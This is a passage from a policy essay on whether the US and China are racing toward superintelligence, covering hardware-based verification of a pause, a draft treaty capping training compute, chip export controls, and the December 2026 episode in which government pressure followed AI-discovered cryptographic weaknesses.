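Dasdan thinks the incentives to race are much harder to escape. He argues that each company or country gains by accelerating, whatever the others do, because a competitor that falls behind may never recover. But he also argues that reckless development would probably have negative expected value even for the winner. If an actor believed this, racing would not be its best choice when the others held back, so accelerating would no longer be best in every case. Dasdan partly concedes this when he says that his argument about shared disaster depends on decision-makers taking the risk into account. He therefore disagrees with Roussel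 and colleagues mainly about what leaders will believe under pressure. He expects them to see defeat as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as distant and only possible.

One of his examples is the war in Ukraine, where both armies went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. This shows how quickly rivals copy a useful weapon, but drones do not threaten their users with a shared catastrophe, so his predictions are a better test. In December 2025 he forecast that voluntary pauses would fail and that companies would weaken their safety commitments as competition grew. Two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. He says a verifiable pause of at least a year that included the major developers would prove him wrong, but none has happened so far.

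### Whether China is racing

American opponents of a pause usually assume that China would carry on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that the United States should race hard for the sake of safety. He argued that a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment, work on safety and then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan needs too many things to go right. China would have to watch its rival approach a decisive advantage without attacking. The United States would then have to coerce a nuclear-armed state without unacceptable consequences, and its leaders would have to care enough about safety to use their lead to pursue it. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

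They do not think war is the most likely outcome, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they worry that a government might take great risks if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and conduct do not suggest that it is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have built and promoted almost the whole story. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. American leaders, by contrast, constantly talk about winning.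 In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

This is useful evidence against treating a Chinese sprint as fact, but it relies on what outsiders can see. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, and a secret state programme would leave few public signs. China could also reach superintelligence without trying to be first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

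If Rendall and colleagues are right, the greatest danger may be that China starts racing because Americans insist it already is. Beijing may still have time to decide whether to race, so persuasion has a better chance there than it would once a race had begun. They recommend bringing Chinese experts into international safety forums and sharing solutions freely, since no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

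### Verification through chips and data centres

Even if both governments came to fear a loss of control, each would still need to know whether the other had stopped, though the more afraid they were, the less sure they would need to be. For the equal states in the payoff table, if the harm they fear is set at 2, pausing is the better choice only for a state that is at least 79 per cent confident its rival will pause too. If the harm is set at 4, 31 per cent is enough. Persuasion can reduce how much verification an agreement needs, but in this range it cannot replace verification.

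Inspectors would have the most success checking hardware. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, and only a few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) proposes mechanisms built into the chips, which could help inspectors check what kind of training the owner had done. The inspectors would visit data centres to make sure nobody had removed or altered these mechanisms.

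He bases his cautious optimism on the record of nuclear inspections. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, though an undetected breach would not appear in that record. Under earlier, weaker systems, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

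To prepare, Baker says, engineers would need an affordable way to check how a chip is used without exposing the owner's data and software to spies. Governments would also need to start a limited system early and give it powers that could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspect the long-range ones, which mattered more to them. Baker estimates that if inspectors visited only large data centres, the direct costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear inspections.

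The main threat to any such system is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Dasdan expects this to erode hardware controls within years, and Rendall and colleagues agree that people may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available machines. Nuclear inspectors had decades to learn from their mistakes because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall every year.

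### What a treaty would have to contain

The draft treaty shows how much work would remain after campaigners had won the argument. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetical operations, or FLOP, that a computer performs in training an AI model.

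| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted, apart from the limits on research |
| Groups of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or weakens verification | Prohibited |

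These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the chips companies already own, since monitoring only new ones would miss a large stock. People could keep using existing models.

The ban on research is the most intrusive part. It is there because research reduces the computing power needed for a given level of capability, threefold each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in just over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to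 monitor them. This might work in a country with a free press and independent courts, but a whistleblower in a closed state would take a terrible risk, as the Soviet biologists who exposed their programme did.

The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against states that refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, impose large costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which is close to what Baker recommends. A slow start would make the treaty easier to accept but leave more time for chips and better methods to spread.

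### Chip controls as leverage

Control over chips gives the United States bargaining power. Scharre and Lamberth note that in 2020 it was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there relied on American equipment. The United States could use the same power to slow AI development in a country that refused inspections, or offer chips to one that accepted them.

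In the model, chip controls widen the capability gap, and their effect depends on how much the laggard fears a loss of control. Two equal states that put *C* at 2 could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race. If they put *C* at 5, equal states would still need trust to pause, but with the gap both would pause without it. Chip controls would therefore work best after persuasion had succeeded in the target country. Before that, its leaders may conclude from the controls that they must catch up.

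The controls are also hard to sustain. Companies want to sell, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Restricting supplies also encourages China to make its own chips, and a separate Chinese industry would weaken American leverage and any inspection system that depends on a few manufacturers.

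### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Governments can restrain AI research quickly when they see a threat to their own secrets. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the discoveries to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

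Anthropic had been more open in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published on 28 July, described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, although the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The moral case for openness or caution was much the same in both months, so the change in secrecy reflected the change in practical danger.

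The government had gone further in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration, which had promised to remove barriers to winning the AI race, asked the companies to pause this work. The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who posted the article's text, highlights its report that the National Security Agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

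Officials made the request knowing of a specific weakness that put their own systems, among others, at risk. No march or open letter appears to have prompted it. They also feared that China could steal the companies' results. Rivalry with China is usually an argument for going faster, but here it was a reason to stop, because a discovery that a rival can copy gives no lasting lead. Rivals might also steal a frontier model, so a government that doubts it can keep its model secret has less to gain from building it first.

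The companies gave up only some publications and perhaps a line of research, and there is no sign that they stopped training more capable models. In their statement, they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The potential gains from superintelligence are much larger, and so far there is no demonstration of a loss of control as concrete as a broken cipher. Even in this small case, which involved a few American companies and their own government, VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.
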